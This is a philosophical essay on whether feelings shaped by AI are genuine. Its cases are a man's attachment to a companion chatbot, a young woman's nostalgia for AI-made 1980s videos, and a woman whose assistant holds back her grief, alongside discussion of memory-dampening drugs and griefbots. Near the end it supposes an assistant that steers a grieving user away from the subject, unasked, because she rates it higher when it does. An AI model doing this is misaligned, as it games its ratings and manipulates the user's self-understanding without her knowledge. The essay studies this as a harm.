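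This would explain why people can confide in a chatbot for months and then have few qualms about wiping its memory. They also don't worry that it is bored or lonely while they are away, as Neuroscience News notes in an article on the view. Both would be hard to understand if they believed someone was there.

Some of the people Pang and colleagues interviewed described something very like make-believe. One said you have to play along, because constantly analysing the algorithm would ruin the romance. Another invented a car crash that had given her partner amnesia, so she wouldn't have to admit the chatbot had run out of memory. A third compared a content filter interrupting an intimate conversation to a chaperone kicking down the bedroom door.

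But some participants worried about how they treated their AIs. The woman who invented the car crash had stopped giving her AI instructions because it felt like bullying him. A man said it would be irresponsible to abandon his AI. People don't normally feel they owe it to a fictional character to finish a book, so fictionalism may describe casual users better than devoted ones.

Blatter and Weber-Guskar, in *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots*, raise a related difficulty. Emotions about fiction usually don't lead people to act. Someone watching *The Shining* may tense up in his seat, but he doesn't run out of the cinema. Yet soldiers have risked their lives to save robots they worked with, and some held a funeral for one that cleared mines. Blatter and Weber-Guskar think fictionalists can explain this if people's knowledge that a robot is only a depiction doesn't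 always affect their emotions, especially when the robot is physically in front of them. In another commentary, Gray and colleagues (2023) reject the comparison with fiction and argue that people treat things that move and talk as real social agents.

Tomas's chatbot has no body, but he too acts on his feelings, and he has organised two years of evenings around it. Weber-Guskar points out that people step out of their ordinary lives to read a novel, and that they cannot change what Anna Karenina does. Tomas's chatbot, however, answers him and is part of his daily routine. Weber-Guskar suspects that few people could keep up a pretence all day, and that if they did, it would be hard to tell from self-delusion.

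Interaction alone doesn't rule out make-believe, since video games respond to their players. But a player usually plays a character, such as a knight or a detective, while Tomas speaks as himself and tells the truth about his brother.

Even if Tomas is pretending, the ethical worries would remain. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, argue that fictionalism offers insight into how people use chatbots but doesn't resolve concerns about dependency, exploitation, delusion and loss of autonomy. People can play a game too much even when they know it is a game. Tomas also confides real secrets, which a company can use whatever he imagines about the listener.

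If a user is playing make-believe with an AI character, some of his tenderness toward it would be appropriate. The character is kind to him in the story, so tenderness is a fitting response, just as grief is when a reader reaches Anna Karenina's death. But the make-believe would not justify turning down a real invitation on the grounds that the character will miss him.

### Whether Tomas's love is genuine

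Wasserman and Liao's four conditions apply to one emotion at a time, and what Tomas calls love includes several.

Tomas's enjoyment of the conversations is probably *responsive*, because he would enjoy them less if an update made the chatbot curt and forgetful. His distress when the service goes down is responsive too, since it ends when the service returns. His sense that the chatbot cares about him is different. He knows it is a program, and if he also believes that programs don't care about anyone, he feels cared for despite his beliefs, like the man who shakes at a small dog he knows is harmless. Tomas could still pass the test if he only imagines that the chatbot cares, but then he should be able to stop imagining it when a real decision depends on whether it does, such as whether to lend a cousin money on the chatbot's advice.

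*Non-exclusivity* requires that his love leave room for other emotions. Nothing suggests that Tomas can no longer miss his brother or be irritated by the chatbot. Rarely seeing anyone would not count against him, because the condition doesn't concern how he spends his time. He would fail it if the nightly comfort had left him unable to feel lonely.

*Proportionality* is easiest to judge by what he would give up for the chatbot. It has listened to him every evening for two years and he relies on it, so it is reasonable for him to be upset at losing it. It would be out of proportion for him to skip his brother's wedding so that the chatbot wouldn't spend the evening alone.

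A man who loves a chatbot meets the condition of *lack of alienation* if he is comfortable with himself and how he spends his evenings. If he sometimes closes the app and wonders who he has become, that counts against his love being genuine, unless he set out to fall for a chatbot. People rarely plan this, so the exception probably doesn't apply to him.

So Tomas's attachment is genuine, and most of it suits its object. His feeling that the chatbot loves him back is also real, but it doesn't suit the chatbot. Whether he loves the chatbot depends on whether love must include caring about something's good for its own sake. If it must, Lott and Hasselberger are right that his love is misplaced, however strong it is. But people also say they love a house or a city, and he could love his chatbot in that way.

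### If the system had feelings

This verdict assumes that the chatbot feels nothing. If it had feelings, some parts of the verdict would change and others would not.

| What Tomas feels | If the chatbot feels nothing | If the chatbot has feelings |
|---|---|---|
| **Enjoyment of their conversations** | Fits, if the conversations are good | Fits, for the same reason |
| **Distress when the service goes down** | Fits, because he has lost something he relies on | Fits, and he may also have reason to worry about the chatbot |
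| **The sense that it cares about him** | Doesn't fit | Fits only if it does care about him |
| **Wanting things to go well for it** | Doesn't fit, because nothing can go well or badly for it | Fits |

Feelings alone wouldn't make the chatbot his friend, since it might not like him. Even if it were fond of him, it might not meet Lott and Hasselberger's requirement that friends welcome the relationship, because a system trained to be affectionate towards every customer probably couldn't do this freely. But if it could feel, their main objection would probably fail, because pain would be bad for it whatever people had built it for.

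Other writers differ on what an AI would need for attachment to it to be genuine. A commenter asked Helton whether having desires would be enough to give a chatbot interests of its own. She replied that she thinks desires require experiences that no language model has. If the commenter is right, Tomas could have reason to care about a system that wanted things but felt nothing. Pruss might still object if the system had feelings like a dog's, because the emotions Pruss has in mind are fitting only towards persons. Weijers and Munn already count some chatbots as friends, so their view doesn't depend on whether chatbots have feelings.

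If the chatbot does care about Tomas but he has no way of knowing, his sense of being cared about is correct only by luck, because he would have felt the same towards a chatbot that felt nothing. In Kahane's terms, the feeling would conform to his reasons without responding to them. People who feel no guilt about wiping a chatbot's memory could be mistaken in the opposite way, since they might have reason to feel guilty.

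## Whether nostalgia for an invented past is genuine

Mara was born in 2004 and has spent months watching AI-made videos of 1985. She longs for a shopping mall that never existed, whereas Tomas's chatbot, whatever it lacks, does exist. One might doubt that her longing is nostalgia, since it is odd to miss a time before you were born. Or one might accept that it is nostalgia but call it misplaced, because the 1985 in the videos isn't the one that happened.

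### The videos of 2025

Videos like the ones Mara watches spread on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube in 2025. 404 Media's *80s Nostalgia AI Slop Is Boomerfying the Masses* describes the usual format, in which young people with feathered hair wonder at how terrible 2025 is and tell the viewer to come back to the 1980s. In one video, a teenager explains that there is no Instagram and that everyone plays outside until the street lights come on. In another, one of two women eating pizza in a mall says, "I bet your malls don't feel alive in 2025."

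One AI-generated montage of 1980s life, set to a Tears for Fears song, has more than 600,000 likes, according to The Star's *Fake AI videos have a new generation loving 1980s life* (2025). An account called Purest Nostalgia has more than 794,000 followers, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI nostalgia is the new comfort food for an anxious internet*. Many fans of the videos were born long after the 1980s, as was Tavaius Dawson, 26, who makes them. He thinks people who grew up with smartphones wish they had lived without them. But Alicia West Fancher, a sales director who remembers the decade, said that the videos made her tear up and that "that's how it was". Other viewers write comments such as "I miss this so bad" without saying whether they lived through the 1980s.

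404 Media's critic called the videos' world "a hallucinatory past that never existed". The Star notes that they show no sign of the AIDS epidemic, crack addiction or rising inequality, though one may show bike lanes that New York didn't have. The psychologist Anna Behler worries that such realistic footage could make real scenes from the past harder to tell from fiction. Dawson replies that he doesn't mean his videos as history and only wants to make people happy. Most of the videos are openly AI-made, so Mara presumably knows that the mall is invented.

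### Whether nostalgia requires a memory

Johannes Hofer coined the word "nostalgia" in a 1688 medical dissertation, combining the Greek words for returning home and pain. He used it for a disease of homesickness whose symptoms included insomnia and palpitations. Later physicians noticed that many Swiss soldiers had it, and some attributed it to ear damage from clanging cowbells.

Howard's *Nostalgia* (2012) describes nostalgia as an emotion people feel when they remember a moment from their own lives, seem to relive it, and find it both desirable and impossible to recover. Howard explicitly leaves aside the longing for bygone eras, so his theory doesn't cover Mara's feeling, though he doesn't deny that it is nostalgia. The title of Flat Hat Magazine's *Anemoia* is a recently coined word for nostalgia for a time you have never known. Green, an interviewee in the piece, says that nostalgia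 has to be about personal memories, which would exclude Mara's feeling, and that using the word for anything else is an understandable mistake.

By Howard's and Green's standard, some of the people who complain about AI-made content have a better claim to nostalgia than Mara does, because they experienced what they miss, even if they may remember it too fondly. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes people who respond to such content by longing for "old YouTube", which they remember as more creative and more personal.

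In *Nostalgia and Mental Simulation* (2018), De Brigard argues that nostalgia doesn't require a memory. He divides nostalgia into a cognitive component (what the person has in mind), an affective one (how it feels) and a conative one (what it makes the person want). In his view, the cognitive component is a mental simulation of an event. Memories are one kind of simulation, but people can also simulate events that never happened to them. His example is Gil, the hero of Woody Allen's film *Midnight in Paris*, who is nostalgic for the Paris of the 1920s, decades before he was born.

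De Brigard cites a survey of 648 people in which adults rated their nostalgia for "not having to worry" at an average of 3.9 out of 5, and for "home" at only 2.9. Other evidence suggests that remembering and imagining use the same mental processes. People with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, also have great difficulty imagining something new, such as lying on a tropical beach. Brain scans show that the same network is active when people remember an event and when they imagine how it might have gone differently.

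The survey shows that nostalgia isn't only about places, but adults who miss not having to worry are presumably thinking of a time when they had no worries. The evidence from amnesia and brain scans is also less decisive than it looks, because two emotions can depend on the same brain processes and still differ. A woman who imagines cheating in an exam so vividly that she feels remorse has made a mistake, because remorse is about something a person has done. Nostalgia might similarly be about something a person has lived through. De Brigard's best evidence may be that many people say they feel nostalgic for times they never knew, and fill websites with descriptions of the feeling.

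The affective component mixes pleasure and pain. In experiments that De Brigard cites, people who had just read a sad story were more likely to report feeling nostalgic than people who had read a neutral one, and loneliness, boredom and even cold had similar effects. He concludes that the unhappiness usually comes first. Someone imagines a pleasant scene, often in unpleasant circumstances, and her attention moves back and forth between the two. The teenagers in Mara's videos supply both the pleasure and the pain by showing her a happy evening and telling her that her own time is terrible.

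De Brigard doesn't think the conative component of nostalgia, the desire it involves, is really a desire to go back. In Gabriel García Márquez's novel *Love in the Time of Cholera*, a young doctor in Paris longs for his Caribbean home, then returns and feels misled by his nostalgia. De Brigard suggests that nostalgic people want certain features of the remembered or imagined scene in their present lives. In a brain-imaging study he cites, nostalgic memories activated regions associated with reward more than other emotional memories did, which could explain why nostalgia moves people to act. But the study used only real memories, so it doesn't show that nostalgia for an imagined era has the same effect.

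By De Brigard's account, Mara is nostalgic because she simulates a scene, has mixed feelings about it, and is trying to bring some of it into her life by buying cassettes. The cassettes won't help much if she really wants friends who visit without texting first.

### Having a claim to a past

In *Nostalgia reconsidered*, Sweeney (2020) imagines a time traveller called Carlssin, who lives in 2020 but has often visited the summer of 2030. The smell of toasted almonds makes him nostalgic for it. Sweeney concludes that what matters for nostalgia is the person's own past, which for Carlssin includes the summer of 2030 even though it lies in the future. She also argues that he longs to feel again what he felt there, rather than for the event itself, since he could simply go back to it.

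Sweeney nevertheless allows that people can be nostalgic for some places they have never lived in. Suppose a couple flee a war shortly before their daughter is born, and bring her up on stories of the house and neighbours she would have had. Sweeney thinks the daughter can be nostalgic for that life because it is the one she should have had, and she has a right to call the place home. Someone who has seen pictures of the Bahamas and longs to go there isn't nostalgic, because he has no such claim to the place.

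Mara looks more like the tourist. Nobody forced her family to leave the 1985 town in the videos, and she would not have grown up in its mall if history had gone differently. Her claim would be a little stronger if her mother had grown up in a similar town and told her about it, but even then she would have a claim only to her mother's town.

Sweeney's two ideas don't fit together perfectly. If nostalgia is a longing for emotions one has felt before, it is unclear how the refugees' daughter can have it, because she never experienced living in that house. Perhaps she longs for what she felt as a child while listening to the stories. Something similar could be true of Mara. Suppose she spent the summer of 2012 cycling with other children and got her first phone two years later. The videos might then stir nostalgia for her own childhood, even though they are set in 1985. Howard and Sweeney could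 both accept that as nostalgia, and Mara would be mistaken only about which year she missed.

### Longing for times one knows were bad

Howard argues that nostalgic people need not judge the past to be better than the present, as philosophers and historians often say they do. He thinks someone can coherently long for a time while knowing how bad it was. His main counterexample is Marcel Proust's narrator, who shivers with pleasure when the taste of a cake dipped in tea brings back his aunt's room, in a town he calls "a trifle depressing" to live in. The memory comes by accident and is over in moments, so it can hardly be a deliberate escape from a disappointing present.

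Nostalgia for an invented past seems unfitting. Suppose a man longs for a winter when he was cold, broke and lonely, though he knows he remembers it as happier than it was. He longs for the winter as if it were worth wanting, but what attracts him is happiness that exists only in his memory of it. Knowing this seems to make matters worse, because he can't excuse his longing by saying he was deceived.

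Howard tentatively suggests that if the man is responding to his memory as a kind of picture, including its glow, his feeling may not have to suit the real winter. We judge feelings about a painting of a massacre by different standards from feelings about the massacre itself. Someone may fittingly enjoy the painting's colours, though it would be monstrous to enjoy the killing. The suggestion depends on how alike memories and artworks are.

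Comparing the man's golden memory to a painting defends his enjoyment of it better than his longing. A gallery visitor can enjoy a painting and want only to look at it. The man can already recall his memory whenever he likes, so if he still longs for something, it must be something other than the memory. If he longs for the winter itself, what that winter was actually like matters again.

Howard was writing about memories, but his suggestion is easier to apply to Mara because she is looking at pictures. Her delight in the dusk and the fountain suits the videos, much as tenderness towards a kind character suits a story. A wish to have lived in 1985 would have to suit the actual year, including its AIDS epidemic. Telling her what the videos leave out would show which of these she feels. If she goes on enjoying them, unbothered, her feeling was about the pictures.

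### AI-made images and false memories

Howard's nostalgic man knows that his memory has improved the past, but AI-made pictures can change what people remember without their noticing. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 Americans 24 images for two minutes, then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Participants next saw a second set, labelled as AI-enhanced. Depending on the group, it contained the same images, AI-edited versions, or short AI-generated videos made from either. The editing had changed 12 of the 24 images, for example by adding a military vehicle or altering a woman's expression. Finally, participants answered questions about the *original* images and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

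| What the group saw second | False memories, out of 12 | Confidence in false memories |
|---|---|---|
| **The original images** | 2.27 | 4.5 |
| **Videos made from the originals** | 2.84 | 4.4 |
| **Edited images** | 3.77 | 5.0 |
| **Videos made from edited images** | 4.64 | 5.4 |

People who saw videos of edited images made about twice as many errors as the control group, and were more confident in those errors. The label didn't prevent this. Because every group saw the label, the experiment can't show whether it helped. Younger people were slightly more susceptible.

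The control group saw the originals twice, so some of the gap may reflect its better memory of the details. The experiment also didn't compare the pictures with a misleading written description. That comparison matters because doctored photographs were no better than plain text at implanting false memories in earlier work cited in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025). The paper reviewed 22 studies of deepfakes, videos that AI has altered to show people doing things they never did, and found the evidence for any effect particular to deepfakes inconclusive. So AI-made pictures probably can distort memory, but it isn't clear that they do so more powerfully than words.

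The participants were also remembering strangers' pictures they had seen a few minutes earlier. Research on people's memories of their own lives is older and did not use AI. In one study that Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe, half the participants developed complete or partial false memories after seeing a fake childhood photograph and doing guided imagery exercises over three interviews. Nobody has shown that watching nostalgia videos on a phone has a similar effect.

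People can also alter pictures of their past without deceiving themselves. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) had 12 people in Australia use AI to edit their own photographs. One woman remembered an unbearably hot day that looked overcast in the photograph, so she added sunshine. Another asked the AI to tidy birthday balloons that had begun to fall. The AI misspelled "Birthday", but she said the result was closer to what she had seen when she first opened the door. Participants generally cared more about how a moment had felt than about accuracy, though they were reluctant to let the AI change anyone's face.

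These people knew at the time what they had changed. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people may eventually forget they edited a picture and remember the edited scene as real. If so, someone could develop a false memory from an image she once knew was invented, without anyone deceiving her.

Suppose Denise, born in 1974, watches the same videos as Mara. After a few months she remembers a fountain in the mall where she and her sister spent their Saturdays, although there never was one. By Howard's standard, Denise's longing can be nostalgia, because she seems to relive a moment of her own life. But insofar as she longs for the fountain, her nostalgia is unfitting. The comparison with paintings doesn't apply to her, because she believes the fountain was part of her childhood. An old photograph of the mall would show her that she was mistaken, but she would probably still miss her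 sister and the Saturdays.

Mara would learn nothing she needed to know from the same photograph, because she never thought she had been there. So the word "nostalgia" fits Denise's feeling better, though Mara is less mistaken about what she longs for.

### Politics and algorithms

De Brigard thinks his theory helps explain why some young people support movements that promise to restore a past they never lived in. A large Polish study found more nostalgia for communism among people who were older, had been better off under communism, or were unhappy now. That pattern is consistent with nostalgia based on memory, but memory can't explain why young people feel it. De Brigard suggests that propaganda gives them the materials to imagine a better past and also persuades them that the present is worse than it is. The contrast is unpleasant, so they act to remove it. He proposes teaching people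 more about what the past was like.

De Brigard presents this as speculation, and he cites no study that follows young people to see whether such imagining affects how they vote. Still, the nostalgia videos contain the same two elements as the propaganda he describes, even though their makers aren't asking for votes. In *Gen Z wishes it were the year 2000*, Lichtenberg (2025) sees a political side to a related fashion, arguing that young people who copy the style of 2000 are also throwing out "woke" rules and releasing something darker. However, baggy jeans and Mara's cassettes are both weak evidence of anyone's politics.

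Pierosara (2025), in *The Future of Nostalgia*, distinguishes *destructive* nostalgia, which tries to get the past back exactly as it was or as people believe it was, from *constructive* nostalgia, which accepts that the past is gone. Constructive nostalgia looks to the past for injustices that still need attention and possibilities that nobody pursued. Pierosara argues that recommendation systems encourage the destructive kind because they use people's past choices to predict what they will want, and so keep bringing back whatever was popular. They can even supply something to be nostalgic about before anyone has felt nostalgic. Pierosara also worries that if the past is always available on a screen, people never have to accept losing it.

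Pierosara would probably put Mara's longing on the destructive side, since a feed offers her the same idealised evening every night. But Pierosara's argument works best for people who have lost something, such as a widow who talks every evening to a chatbot that imitates her husband. Mara never had the life in the videos, so she isn't refusing to accept a loss. Her longing could also become constructive if the videos made her ask why so few children in her town play outside, and whether anyone could change that. She would then be using an imagined past to criticise the present. Pierosara doesn't test how often algorithms lead people to either kind of longing.

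### Whether Mara's longing is her own

Even if Mara's longing isn't nostalgia in the strict sense, it can still be authentic. She identifies with it strongly enough to spend money on it, so Frankfurt would call it hers. On Christman's later view, it is hers if she would still accept it after learning how creators and platforms had cultivated it. She knows most of this already, but she might feel differently if she learned that the feed showed her such videos only because she lingered on them when she was lonely.

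The origin of her longing for 1985 doesn't stop it from being genuine either, because the videos didn't bypass her judgment, and she can still laugh at the hairstyles. Her opinion of her own time is more worrying. For months, AI-generated people have told her that friendship was better before phones. If the videos are part of why she thinks her own life is empty, then they helped create both the longing and the discontent that makes 1985 attractive.

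Some parts of Mara's longing may be more fitting than others. Her pleasure in the scenes fits the videos, and her wish for more unplanned company may well fit her life. But the soft voice that asks whether she remembers also invites her to feel that someone has taken something from her. If she does feel robbed of 1985, that feeling is misplaced, because she never had it.

Someone who cares mainly about wellbeing would ask what the longing leads the viewer to do. Fast Company Middle East cites a survey in which 63% of people said they turned to nostalgia when modern life overwhelmed them, so the videos may comfort as well as unsettle her. If she starts leaving her phone at home and cycling with friends in the evening, the longing has done her good. If she comes home disappointed because her friends weren't like the children in the videos, and opens the app again, she may want the invented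 place itself, which neither her own time nor the real 1985 could give her.

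## Whether suppressing a feeling differs from producing one

Mara can examine her longing and Tomas his attachment, but Ines has no grief to examine. Since her mother's funeral in the spring, her AI assistant has held back emails about the estate and steered her away from talking about the hospital, and by autumn she still hasn't cried.

The usual tests of authenticity examine a feeling someone has. Frankfurt asks whether the person approves of it, and Wasserman and Liao ask whether it responds to the facts. Neither question helps when the feeling is missing, as Ines's grief is. She probably approves of her calm, but the calm isn't about her mother. Emotions also direct attention, so a daughter who isn't grieving is less likely to notice that something is missing. If affective self-alienation happens at all, it should be hardest to detect when the system has removed a feeling.

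*Memory-Modulation* (Lavazza, 2018) discusses a related objection to drugs that would make people forget. People normally change gradually, so they can foresee roughly what they will be like afterwards. A drug would change them at once, with no stages in between to compare. Ines's case suggests that speed isn't the main problem, because her assistant worked over several months and she still didn't see the change.

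People sometimes notice a missing feeling, usually because they expected to have it. A father who feels nothing for his baby daughter may worry about it for weeks. Ines may well wonder why she hasn't cried, since people expect tears after a mother's death. She would be less likely to notice that she no longer minded a colleague taking credit for her work.

### Dampening painful memories

Much of the debate about dampening painful memories has concerned propranolol, a common heart drug that may weaken a memory's emotional force. Sandberg's *Am I allowed to throw away my memories* describes a small experiment in which volunteers learned to fear a signal paired with an electric shock. The next day, researchers gave them either propranolol or a placebo before showing them the signal again. On the third day, the propranolol group startled less than the placebo group. Researchers have had trouble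 reproducing some other early results with the drug.

*Blunting* a memory leaves its facts in place, unlike *erasing* it. *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness* (Erler, 2022) reports that scientists have reversibly switched off a fear memory in rats, but that selectively erasing a person's memory of an event remains speculative.

The US President's Council on Bioethics worried that even blunting a feeling would falsify people's view of the world. It imagined a man who sees a murder and immediately takes propranolol so that the memory won't haunt him. Years later he can describe the killing accurately, but he may think it wasn't so terrible. People judge how bad an event was partly by how they feel when they remember it, so a drug that removes the feeling may also change the judgment.

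The Council also imagined Lady Macbeth cured of her guilt. In the 2011 version of his paper on memory modification, Erler distinguishes two versions of her. The amnesiac Lady Macbeth erases her memory of the murder and so believes something false about herself. The carefree Lady Macbeth remembers everything but no longer feels bad about it. Erler thinks she too is inauthentic, though she needn't believe anything false about what happened and may wholeheartedly approve of her peace of mind. She was disposed to feel guilty, had good reason to, and deliberately prevented it. An assassin who had never felt guilt would be callous, but Erler wouldn't call him inauthentic, because he hasn't prevented any guilt he would otherwise have felt.

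Erler's later paper gives some reason to doubt that blunting could produce a carefree Lady Macbeth. The methods under study mostly target learned fear. Someone who still knows she did something terrible and still thinks it was wrong will probably feel guilty even without that fear.

Elisabeth, another of Erler's examples, is a harder case. Girls at school excluded and bullied her. She now has a good career and a happy family, but still resents her old classmates and avoids reunions because nobody has apologised. Her friend Sonya had similar experiences and bears no grudge. Elisabeth envies her, blunts the memories, and can then forgive everyone without an apology. Erler assumes that both women's original reactions were reasonable, but still calls Elisabeth's choice inauthentic because she gave up a reasonable response that was her own.

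That seems too strong if it means Elisabeth should have kept her resentment. She might have softened without the drug if a classmate had described her own fear of the same girls, but then Elisabeth would have learned something that bore on her resentment. She learns nothing like that from the drug. Erler makes the same objection to repeating positive mantras every day, if they work without changing her mind about anything, so the objection isn't specific to drugs.

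Liao and Sandberg are more permissive in *The normativity of memory modification* (2008). They propose letting individuals decide, as long as they don't harm others, don't harm themselves in certain ways, and have no duty to keep the memory. A Holocaust survivor might have such a duty, because other people need the testimony. In *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu consider someone who is hit by a drunk driver and has the memory softened in hospital. When the driver later asks for forgiveness, the victim may give it too easily. Forgiving involves overcoming resentment, so a person who feels none may not really be forgiving. Elisabeth may similarly have stopped minding what her classmates did without forgiving them.

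But Sandberg points out that it would be absurd to leave a rape victim suffering just so that she can fully hate her rapist. Erler largely agrees that other considerations can outweigh truthfulness. In 2011 he accepted that a man might erase memories of abuse if nothing else relieved his suffering, and in 2022 he described erasing memories as often less than ideal but not forbidden. They still disagree, mostly about how much weight to give a painful feeling that someone has reason to have.

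The condition about harming oneself is the hardest to apply because the person may lose the ability to recognise the harm. *Memory Modification and Authenticity* (Leuenberger, 2022) argues that deleting an important memory can leave a gap in a person's understanding of her own actions. A woman who erased her memory of an assault might still avoid a certain street without knowing why. Blunting would leave her able to explain her behaviour, which is a good reason to prefer it.

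### Drugs that end love

The case for removing a feeling is strongest when the feeling keeps someone in danger. *If I Could Just Stop Loving You* (Earp, Wudarczyk and colleagues, 2013) retells a journalist's account of Bonnie, a Canadian newlywed. Her husband broke one of her fingers, then wept and apologised, and she believed he wouldn't do it again. The violence got much worse. Part of her wanted to leave, but whenever he became sweet and remorseful she fell in love with him again.

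Earp and his co-authors argue that a drug to end such love would be easiest to justify when the love is clearly harmful and needs to end, the person wants the drug, it would help her follow her considered goals when her feelings pull the other way, and she may be unable to overcome those feelings without it. They suggest that the last condition could be too strict, since a person might manage without the drug but only through long suffering that taught her nothing. They think forcing the drug on a victim who doesn't want to leave would require very strong evidence that she couldn't decide for herself and was at risk of serious harm.

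Consent and considered goals aren't enough to justify suppressing a feeling. Erler describes Oscar, a gay man who is ashamed of his attraction to men. After ten years of failed therapy, he gladly takes a new drug that removes the attraction. Oscar wants the treatment, it serves his higher-order goals, and nothing else has worked. He differs from Bonnie only on the first condition, which concerns harm. Her love exposes her to a violent man, whereas the harm to Oscar comes from his shame. Earp and colleagues consider attempts to repress healthy attractions seriously misguided, and urge extreme caution even when a competent adult asks for help.

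Diana Aurenque and Christopher McDougall object that a battered woman first needs the police, social services and legal help. *The Medicalization of Love* accepts this but adds that a few women may need medicine as well. For now the choice is hypothetical. Drugs that block oxytocin or dopamine can stop female prairie voles from bonding with a mate, but in 2013 Earp and his co-authors knew of no study that had directly measured how such drugs affect romantic attachment in adult humans. Long (2025), in *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy*, still has to assume that a suitable drug will exist.

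Long compares taking the drug to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so he couldn't follow the Sirens. Someone who has decided to leave a partner knows she may weaken on a lonely evening, so she takes the drug now to protect her decision. Long argues that this answers the charge of inauthenticity, because she already wanted to leave and the drug only strengthens that wish against another of her own desires.

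The argument works well for Bonnie, but the comparison with Ulysses is imperfect. The ropes stopped him from acting, though he still heard the song and wanted to follow it. A drug that ended love would be more like the wax in the sailors' ears. A woman who blocked her former partner's number could still miss him and reconsider, but one who took the drug might lose the feelings that would have made her reconsider. This hardly matters if he used to beat her, and matters more if she left him after a dull winter, which Long also mentions as a reason for breaking up.

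### Removing an offender's remorse

Suppose a driver has killed a cyclist while texting and wants a drug to end his remorse. Pugh and Maslen, in *‘Drugs That Make You Feel Bad’?*, divide remorse into beliefs, feelings and motives. The driver believes he killed the cyclist, seriously wronged someone and is to blame. He feels sorrow, sympathy for his victim and self-hatred. He intends never to do it again and wants to make amends.

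A drug might remove only the pain of remorse, but the other parts may not last without it. Pugh and Maslen consider the view that someone who feels nothing about hurting another person doesn't really believe it was wrong. If this is right, the driver could say all the right things in court and still have lost his remorse. Even if the view is wrong, he may be less likely to write to the cyclist's family.

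The driver could want the drug as sincerely as Bonnie wants hers. But Bonnie's husband isn't entitled to her love, whereas the cyclist's family may reasonably expect the driver to care about what he did. His remorse also fits what he did, which is still true. Bonnie's love is based on her husband's apologies and doesn't take into account what he does between them.

Erler's example of Carl involves both kinds of feeling. Carl suffered years of abuse, became a criminal and shot a policeman. Psychiatrists offer him parole if he lets them replace his memories of the abuse and of his worst crimes. One could support easing his memories of the abuse but oppose erasing his memory of the shooting.

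Even fitting remorse can be too much. If the driver can't sleep or work ten years later, a treatment that let him function could be justified, provided he could still feel sorry when he thought about the cyclist.

### Regulating a feeling and ending it

Some feelings outlast their reasons. A woman may still be furious with her brother over a loan he has repaid with an apology, or a man may still fear a junction that the council rebuilt after his accident. Ending these feelings brings people closer to the facts. When the reasons remain, it is usually better to weaken or postpone the feeling, so that it can still return when the person thinks about what it concerns.

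Grief doesn't fit either group well. Ines's mother will still be dead in ten years, so the reason for grief doesn't expire the way a reason for anger does when a loan is repaid. Yet few people think Ines should grieve as intensely then as in the first month. Her reason to grieve, which is what Kahane calls an affective reason, therefore doesn't settle how long or how intensely she should grieve, but it does count against a calm that leaves her unable to grieve at all.

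### Chatbots of the dead

Some mourners use griefbots, or deadbots, which are chatbots that imitate the person they have lost. These might suppress grief by making the death seem less final, or help people grieve by letting them say goodbye. Researchers have barely begun to study which happens.

Undark (2024) describes interviews with ten mourners who had used chatbots. According to the researcher, Xygkou, most used the chatbots for less than a year, to get through the first and most intense stage of grief. They knew they were talking to software and didn't mind. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 users and found that they constructed the version of the dead person they talked to. A son who corrects a chatbot of his father until it sounds right may therefore also be shaping his own memory of his father.

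Smithsonian magazine's *Would you chat with an AI ghost of a deceased loved one?* describes a study published in June 2026 that observed 16 bereaved volunteers using the technology. The volunteers each described someone they had lost and then exchanged text messages with two simulations. A researcher checked each reply before the volunteer saw it. Science News' *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* reports that the conversations comforted people even when the chatbots got facts wrong.

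That finding offers limited reassurance. If a daughter takes comfort from a message about a holiday that never happened, her comfort may have little to do with who her mother was. The volunteers had also agreed in advance to try a simulation, and a commercial app has no researcher reading each message first. The team told The Debrief that it still has to study the psychological risks and benefits of prolonged use.

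*Digital grief technology to support bereavement*, a systematic review of 30 articles, found reductions in grief and depressive symptoms along with notable risks. But it also covered support groups, online therapy and memorial pages, so the benefits may not come from griefbots. Interviewees in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* expected griefbots to comfort people and continue the relationship, but the interviews measured attitudes, not effects. None of this work shows whether people who use a griefbot grieve less, or later, than they otherwise would have. By contrast, researchers have tested other kinds of help for bereaved people in more than a hundred randomized trials, and there is moderately strong evidence that individual psychotherapy eases grief.

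### Chatbots that coach people to reinterpret events

Therapists often teach *cognitive reappraisal*, which means changing a feeling by thinking differently about what caused it. A man whose girlfriend has left may be miserable partly because he has concluded that nobody will ever love him. A chatbot can ask what evidence he has for this and whether he would say it to a friend in the same situation.

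Researchers have tested such a chatbot in a randomized trial with people distressed by a breakup. The trial does not show whether the chatbot works better than another activity that takes as much time and attention, or what repeated sessions would do, so it provides little evidence about someone who uses a chatbot this way every night.

Reappraisal has an advantage over propranolol, and over feeds that lower anger by hiding hostile posts, because it gives people a thought they can reject. If the man feels better because he sees that one breakup doesn't prove he is unlovable, he has corrected a false belief that was part of the reason for his misery. But a coach can also talk people out of feelings that fit their situation. If Bonnie's chatbot had suggested that her husband was under stress and hadn't meant it, she might have felt calmer and stayed. In a trial that measured only distress,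 this would have counted as a success.

### Whether Ines's calm is her own

Suppose that after the funeral Ines tells her assistant that she has to keep working until December and can't face the hospital or the estate before then. She asks it to hold back emails about either and steer her away from the subject. She can see what it has held back and can change the instruction.

Ines is regulating her emotions, and the calm is authentically hers. She chose it for a reason, she knows why she hasn't cried, and she has postponed her grief without giving it up. Farina contrasts manipulation with influence whose reasons the person can see, such as a friend inviting you to go running after you said you want to run more. The assistant's help is open to Ines in the same way.

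If Ines starts talking about the hospital in October, she may be weakening, as Ulysses did at the mast, or she may have changed her mind. Ulysses told his sailors to ignore him because following the Sirens would have killed him. Talking about her mother is not dangerous in that way, so the assistant should remind Ines of her instruction and ask whether she still wants it. Simply changing the subject would enforce her earlier wish against what may be her present one.

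In another version, Ines never asks for calm. The assistant steers the conversation away from the hospital because it has learned that she gives it better ratings when it does. She sleeps just as well and feels just as calm, but she doesn't know why. She may decide that she is stronger than she thought, or that she can't have loved her mother very much. The assistant has told her nothing false, but it has led her to misunderstand why she isn't crying. This harm is specific to suppression, because people draw conclusions about themselves from what they don't feel.

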